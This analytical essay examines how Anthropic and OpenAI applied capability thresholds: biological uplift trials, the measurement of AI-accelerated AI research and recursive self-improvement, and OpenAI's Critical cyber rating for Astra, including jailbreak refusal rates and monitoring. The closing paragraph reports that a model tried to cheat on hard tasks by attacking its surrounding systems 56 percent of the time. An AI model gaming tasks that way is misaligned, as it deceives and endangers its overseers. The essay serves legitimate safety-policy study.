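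The evidence was also narrower than the threshold, which covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on British and American government institutes. A US nuclear agency helped test for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

The new protections included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons, along with tighter security for Opus 4's weights. *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls the step a precaution that Anthropic's policy allowed, and says the company might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. The policy arguably required the step, since Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold.

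### OpenAI reaches the same position

OpenAI made much the same decision two months later. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described new safeguards the company was adding as its models improved. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* confirms.

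OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledges that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* uses almost identical wording for the company's next major model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the ChatGPT agent decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

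Although the two companies worded their thresholds differently, both thresholds therefore had the same trigger in practice, which was that the company could no longer show its model was safe. Neither company had much direct evidence of how much its model would help people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which reviewed seven developers that July, credited only Anthropic with a human trial on biological weapons, and that trial ended with a written plan.

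### Novices in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out the skill of working with living cells, which many specialists regard as the real obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill directly. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. This one recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

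Over eight weeks, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to find the right supplies in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

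Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

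The trial was too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because success was rarer than that, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require roughly 350 people in each group.

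The upper end of the range, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable. If models had stopped improving, this would have been a fair but inconclusive argument for ruling the danger out. The participants may have got less from the models than a practised user would, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. On the other hand, the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, so nobody had to obtain materials.

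*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a model's wrong answers, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. High scores on computer-based tests are therefore poor evidence that a novice could do the work by hand.

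The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts sooner and that help matters more. This is a good objection to relying on one threshold, but it doesn't undermine the trial as a test of Anthropic's threshold for people with basic training, because that threshold is about novices.

### The grey zone

On 24 February 2026, Karnofsky published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By then he worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite of its policy. He wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from novices was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. He did not name the trial and described its results as forthcoming, but it was probably the laboratory study, which is dated six days before he published. Anthropic staff had helped design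 the study, and the Frontier Model Forum had helped fund it.

Anthropic gave a similar account on the same day. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it had supported was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their result almost eight months after the first session. In the invented example above, eight months of progress would use up 24 points of the buffer.

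Karnofsky calls this range the grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough that governments would act on the news. He thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would appear to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals carried on.

Karnofsky adds that severe consequences distort the tests. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the capability, although he does not think it made any unreasonable calls. He is defending a change he wanted, but his account also reflects badly on his employer, which makes it more believable.

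The best reply to the argument is what happened with Opus 4. Because the trigger was set at "cannot rule out", it required no proof of danger. It fired while the evidence was still ambiguous, and Anthropic applied strong safeguards. Karnofsky himself believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks. The trigger was only partly responsible, since Anthropic had decided to strengthen its protections before it finished testing Opus 4. But it made that decision because it saw that its models were approaching the threshold, and a safety buffer is meant to prompt this kind of early action.

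The grey zone is therefore a much stronger objection to some responses than to others. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that it prevents a disaster, multiplied by the damage, is greater than its cost. For a hypothetical disaster that would cause $10 billion of damage, $20 million safeguards are worthwhile if they have more than a 0.2 percent chance of preventing it, but a $4 billion pause would need a chance of more than 40 percent. Ambiguous evidence can justify the safeguards without coming close to justifying the pause. A company's own calculations will also tend to favour continuing, because it bears the whole cost of pausing and only part of the damage from a disaster.

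Persuading others is harder still. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and rival companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Being unable to show that a model was safe was enough reason for the company to act under its own rule, but it gave nobody else a strong reason to follow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of tests would.

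A trigger of this kind also works only once. After models saturate the quick tests, those tests can't rule out that any later model has crossed the threshold. Every new model then sets off the trigger, regardless of how much more dangerous it is than the last. The company then needs a higher threshold, with tests that models can still fail. In 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against a threshold for novel weapons and judged that the model had not crossed it. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that assessment, the model tended to overcomplicate plans and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

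## A threshold on the speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI improves, with AI doing much of the work. Its weapons thresholds, by contrast, give no figure for how much help is too much. On 10 November 2026, after months of estimates at or just below a twofold speedup, Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold.

The threshold addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. As written, the threshold covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it expects AI systems to be strong in that field, finds it easier to assess than the others, and thinks fast progress in AI alone could quickly bring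 on all the other dangers.

### What counts as double

Under the policy in force since 8 July 2026, a company whose models could replace its whole research staff has met the threshold, provided that the models' cost is within a factor of five of being competitive. Anthropic can also meet it without such a model, through a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. That requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
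- The new rate is double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

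Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would therefore have to improve algorithms three times as fast to double the overall pace. For this reason, Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is a smaller change than doubling the rate of progress.

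### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no separate threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. It worried that such models might bring advances faster than it could evaluate them, and thought they might be an early sign of automated research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. The lower one covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. After the complete rewrite of February 2026, it changed the criteria for automated research in April and again in July. It called the April changes mostly clarifications, though some were substantive.

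Anthropic's July change excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress, on the grounds that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway one. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall to half its old pace, but AI tools double researchers' output of ideas and keep the pace steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

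This change made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect one week before the cut-off date for the company's next risk report. The reasoning follows from the danger the threshold is meant to catch, though the timing invites suspicion. The change doesn't seem to have decided the result. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Under the July text, such a doubling is no longer enough to reach the threshold.

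### Just under two in August

Anthropic published that risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

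The August report rated the risk low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind the rating, since models had saturated the company's best task-based tests. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. Because tests of single tasks were no longer very informative, the company had to look at the pace of progress.

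Anthropic publicly estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", based on leading indicators, which are measurements that should change before the scores of finished models do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, and believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

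The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

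"Less than 2" is a true description of 1.97, but few readers would guess from it that the shortfall was only 1.5 percent, or that the company itself thought a crossing plausible. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more. A sharp number can mislead because readers take a result on either side of it as a definite yes or no, and in this case nobody could tell which was correct.

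On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. A crossing would be compatible with low risk because it is supposed to come before the danger does.

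### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR released a larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

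Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had far more access than outsiders usually get, but could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the published text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Its main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3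 or 3.

METR's best public estimate, 1.9, is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below the threshold of 2. A rough calculation illustrates this. It treats the published interval as a range of probabilities for the true value, which strictly it is not, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the curve is centred at 1.9, the chance that the true value is above 2 is about 37 to 40 percent. But the interval is slightly lopsided. Its midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 2.05, and a curve centred there would put the chance at 56 percent. The calculation leaves out all uncertainty about what to measure.

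### The baseline and the index

The first uncertainty about what to measure is the baseline. METR compared the past year with the nineteen months before it. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it has seen *without* significant help from AI, which could be slower or faster than METR's baseline. If AI tools had already raised the pace by 10 percent in METR's earlier period, progress without them was slower than METR's baseline, and the factor of 1.9 should be about 2.1. If instead the fastest three generations of models improved 10 percent faster than the average for that period, the factor should be about 1.7. Either correction is small, but it would show more clearly than the measured factor whether the threshold has been met.

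The policy also doesn't specify an index. It refers to aggregate capabilities and gives an example in terms of computing and efficiency, so anyone applying it has to choose a scale. On the AECI, METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration was not real. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the acceleration would be real but the wider comparison would hide it.

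Even the shape of the line on METR's graph is open to argument. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw the graph in several ways. dprkay suspected that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued along a somewhat steeper line. METR had ruled out a jump alone as the explanation, but a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep fitted the points quite well.

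| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times |
| METR's other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's version with a jump and a steeper line | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

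The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces its rise through the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in that for a Haiku model, and then to 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's newest internal models. Someone with only the public models could still fairly argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but they would be relying on too little evidence.

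dprkay's figures also show how fine the disputed distinction is. They put the current trend at about 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points, and an exact doubling would be about 30.5. The difference between meeting the threshold and missing it is therefore about 1.5 points over a whole year. On the same graph, two pairs of models that dprkay takes to be different snapshots of the same trained model lie 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. As with a nuclear test slightly over 150 kilotons, a reading this close to the limit has little meaning by itself.

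### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A doubling counts towards the threshold only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the extra pace in the 1.9 estimate, it alone would have raised the rate of progress by about 72 percent, which is much more than the policy requires.

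The acceleration that began in late 2025 probably had other causes too, as METR acknowledged. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but the published text redacts it.

The best rival explanation comes from an outside commentator, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they showed a similar speed-up in late 2025. If each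 company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later.

Epoch AI's findings give this account some support. It found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves fitted the data well, and Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate of growth.

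The account explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than it explains why the faster pace has continued, which METR attributes mainly to AI. A new training method could bring easy gains that then run out, in which case something else must be sustaining the pace a year later. But a better method might also raise the pace permanently. The interviews and internal data could help decide between these possibilities, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view.

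### Ten times faster research for twice the progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) compared the public report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This conclusion was firmer than the study's own, though Cotra had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version.

Cotra then worked out, in three steps, how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it had doubled the overall pace:

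1. As in Anthropic's example, better algorithms had to supply all the extra progress, so they would need to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, speeding up discovery by some factor through labour alone takes the square of that factor. Two to three times faster discovery therefore needs about four to nine times as much effective labour.
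3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, the help from AI would have to be greater still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models, but people are not very good judges of their own productivity. The figure also depends heavily on the model's assumption about computing. If computing mattered more than labour, the required speed-up would be larger.

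The calculation explains why a threshold on progress is hard to compare with what people inside a company notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but called this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. A company could see an eightfold rise in code and a tenfold speed-up in its researchers' work, and still have to argue about whether progress had doubled. Had Anthropic set the threshold at a doubling of researchers' productivity, it would have met it much sooner, with a much smaller effect on AI's overall progress.

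Cotra's conclusion that the threshold had been crossed has more support than the 1.9 estimate alone would give it, because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it *expects*. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A company at 1.9 that expects its next models to arrive even faster has met the condition before any measurement reaches 2.

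### The share-offering filings

Anthropic took the same route four days later in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that an American company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
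| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

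In the last filing, Anthropic made clear that it was not relying on its observations of current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the filing, dated one day apart, can both be right, although they appear to contradict each other. The system card is a developer's report on one model, Mythos 5.2, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The filing concerns the pace of the company's work as a whole. The threshold is odd, though, because it is based on the pace of progress, but Anthropic uses it to define which models count as "highly capable", a label on which several of its other promises depend. That pace describes a series of models and the people and computers producing them, so a company can meet the threshold without having a particular model to label.

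Relying on expectations was sensible because evidence of faster research arrives late. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A model's score reflects research done months earlier, and dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take three to six months to show up. On dprkay's figures, a doubled pace would then add only about 1.3 index points a month beyond the old trend. An evaluator who waited for a clear change in the trend would learn about the acceleration well after it began, when the faster research had already produced more models.

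When a company acts on a forecast, outsiders have much less to check. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen forecasts of a future model's results, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment, along with a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, because publishing methods for faster AI research would spread the danger the threshold is meant to address, but it doesn't explain why the company could not give an expected rate or a date.

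METR's review partly makes up for this, because a group that Anthropic did not pay saw the private evidence and thought a doubling was likely. But METR finished its work at the company on 29 October, before the determination, and assessed the pace of research at that time, so its findings are not an audit of the forecast. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

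### What the number was good for

It is fair to call this a failure of measurement. Even with unusual access to the data, METR could not determine which side of the number Anthropic was on, and the company eventually relied on its judgment about models it had not yet released. The number left almost as much room for interpretation as the word "significantly" in the weapons thresholds.

Using a number still made Anthropic's claim easier to check. METR could compare the 1.97 it calculated from the private report with the public "less than a factor of 2" only because the threshold was a number. Critics could propose other baselines and curves, and anyone can see how much each would change the answer. If the threshold had been "dramatic acceleration" with no figure, Anthropic's public account in August would have been almost impossible to fault.

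By Anthropic's own account, the threshold also triggered before any current model had met it, as a warning should. But securities law may have done as much as the safety policy to prompt the disclosure. The declaration appeared in a prospectus, and American law makes a company liable for misleading investors there. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Still, without the threshold, Anthropic would have had no definite event to disclose.

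Declaring the threshold crossed may not have hurt Anthropic, either. Investors could take faster research as a warning or as a selling point. Karnofsky described great pressure to deny that a threshold had been crossed when crossing it would have meant a pause, but the 2026 policy attaches no automatic pause to this one. Anthropic's willingness to declare the crossing in November is therefore weak evidence that it would do so when more was at stake.

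The gap between 1.9 and 2 hardly matters for deciding what to do. By November, both METR and Anthropic believed that AI was substantially speeding up AI research and that the effect could grow, and a careful company would respond in much the same way at either value. The forecast matters more because Anthropic acted on it. If the company published even a rough range for the pace it expects over the next year, readers could compare that range with the models that follow and judge how far to trust the next determination of this kind.

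## What happens when a threshold is crossed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised a pause whenever its models advanced faster than its protections. Over the next three years, Anthropic and OpenAI both reached thresholds, carried out some of the responses they had promised and rewrote others. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, its policy did not require it to stop anything.

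### Five kinds of response

| Response | Example | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A report | Anthropic's regular risk reports | Staff time, and embarrassment if the findings are bad |
| Safeguards on use | Filters that block help with biological weapons | Computing power, and customers whose harmless requests the filters refuse |
| Security | Limits on copying model weights | Slower work for the company's own researchers |
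| Restricted release | Advanced hacking abilities for selected testers only | Lost sales |
| A pause | Two weeks without certain training | Lost time against rivals |

The first four responses let a company keep building models, and mostly keep selling them, while it deals with the crossed threshold. A pause costs the company far more. Most of the clauses that loosen commitments, and most of the arguments, are about pauses.

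### Clauses that loosen the promise

A developer could invoke METR's 2023 escape clause only if it openly admitted that its own work was unsafe, had lobbied intensively for regulation, and kept working with governments towards limits on all developers, including itself.

GovAI describes how Anthropic widened its version of the exception. The 2023 policy required an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The next version required only that a rival be less careful. The February 2026 policy then reversed the default.

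| Policy | When the company may use weaker protections |
|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Rivals pose an unacceptable risk and every other remedy has failed |
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | When a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | When a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards |
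| Anthropic, February 2026 | By default, until rivals adopt stronger ones or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic can stay at the lower level of protection without making a decision, whereas the older one required someone at the company to decide to lower the protections and defend that decision.

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI promises only to stay more protective than that rival, so how far its protections can fall depends on the least careful company.

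A company that can rewrite its policy may not need any of these clauses. Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because he began pushing for the February 2026 version a year before it appeared. Such internal resistance does restrain the company, but outsiders cannot see or enforce it, and it slows efforts to improve the policy as much as efforts to weaken it.

### Why a costlier response needs more proof

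Under a voluntary policy, the same company sets the threshold, interprets the evidence and pays for the response. It therefore has an incentive to demand more proof that the threshold has been crossed when the response would be more expensive.

In an invented example, releasing a dangerous model without a response would do $100 billion of damage. The company itself would bear $10 billion of that, in lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. A response in time would prevent all of it. The company gains by responding when

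chance that the model is dangerous × $10 billion > cost of the response

It therefore needs a level of proof equal to the cost of the response divided by $10 billion. For the world as a whole, the cost is divided by $100 billion instead.

| Response | Cost | Chance of danger at which the company gains | Chance of danger at which the world gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $100 million | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
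| Restricted release | $1 billion | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Short pause | $6 billion | 60 percent | 6 percent |
| Long pause | $12 billion | Never | 12 percent |

If the tests suggest a 30 percent chance of danger, the company gains from adding filters or restricting the release but loses from either type of pause, while the world would gain from any of these four measures. The company can choose badly without anyone lying, because staff who accepted ambiguous evidence as reason enough to add filters can ask for one more test when the same evidence would mean a pause.

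In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards when it was unclear whether their models had crossed a threshold. But crossing Anthropic's higher thresholds implied a pause under its old policy, and Karnofsky felt pressure to find that the models had not crossed them. The record would look the same if the models really were below those thresholds, so it is not evidence that anyone misread a test.

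### What ASL-3 changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 is the best-documented response. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the effect on jailbreak resistance a partial success. Researchers prioritized the company's conversation filters, known as Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

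Besides the people who built the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the filters had blocked, ruled on exemption requests, and made sure that partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

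Anthropic also wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The report therefore discouraged Anthropic from weakening its safeguards, although it didn't forbid any particular change.

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay doubts that the filters achieved much. The commenter estimates that about ten hours of effort will jailbreak essentially any model, which would hardly delay someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, but admits to thinking about the question for only about five hours. Even if the estimate is right, the filters may stop less skilled or less patient people, and the threshold that triggered them was about novices.

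Karnofsky's assessment of the security work is mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security team's capacity sooner and concentrate on protecting model weights. One of the main measures was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's network. Weights are very large files, so a thief limited to one megabyte a second would need more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, which gives defenders time to notice. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that protect against most kinds of attack.

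Anthropic also revised the security standard, with the change taking effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation. The revision excluded theft by "sophisticated insiders", a group that included employees with access to the systems that process model weights. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

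The revised text described more accurately what Anthropic could do. But a company is supposed to hold back a model until the required protection is ready, and Anthropic instead narrowed what the protection had to cover. Judging whether a company kept an if-then commitment therefore requires comparing versions of the required response as well as versions of the trigger.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

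OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. A model that can break into well-defended systems may do damage before any customer has access to it. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework called on OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

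OpenAI was already tightening security when the question arose. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

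| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned training run and many other Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
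| 3 September | Released Astra |

The evidence for the rating came partly from standard tests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

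Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it is narrower than the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI applied the rating without waiting for a larger sample.

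Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads it. On 7 August, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, so the instruction to halt did not yet clearly apply. By 1 September, when it found that Astra was Critical, it also judged the safeguards sufficient. By its own assessments, then, Astra was never both Critical and inadequately protected. But OpenAI was still working out its requirements after the warning, and some Astra training and testing could continue because it met the new controls in mid-August. Within four weeks, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged that Astra met it. An if-then commitment is meant to settle the standard earlier, before the model is finished.

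*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) described the August slowdown as perhaps the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of its own AI's capabilities. The two-week training pause is weaker support for tripwires, because OpenAI attributes it to the break-in at Hugging Face. That break-in, the company's most serious hacking incident, happened in a test with lowered safeguards. It involved a model OpenAI had not rated Critical, so the threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability gave no warning of it.

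OpenAI's response was nonetheless substantial. It estimated on 18 August that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small if-then commitment, with a visible trigger, a deadline and a default of stopping. Following it causes little disruption, since a false alarm interrupts only one piece of work.

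Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for attacks. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has an 83 percent chance of at least one success, which is why OpenAI added separate filters and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat 56 percent of the time, while Astra never tried.

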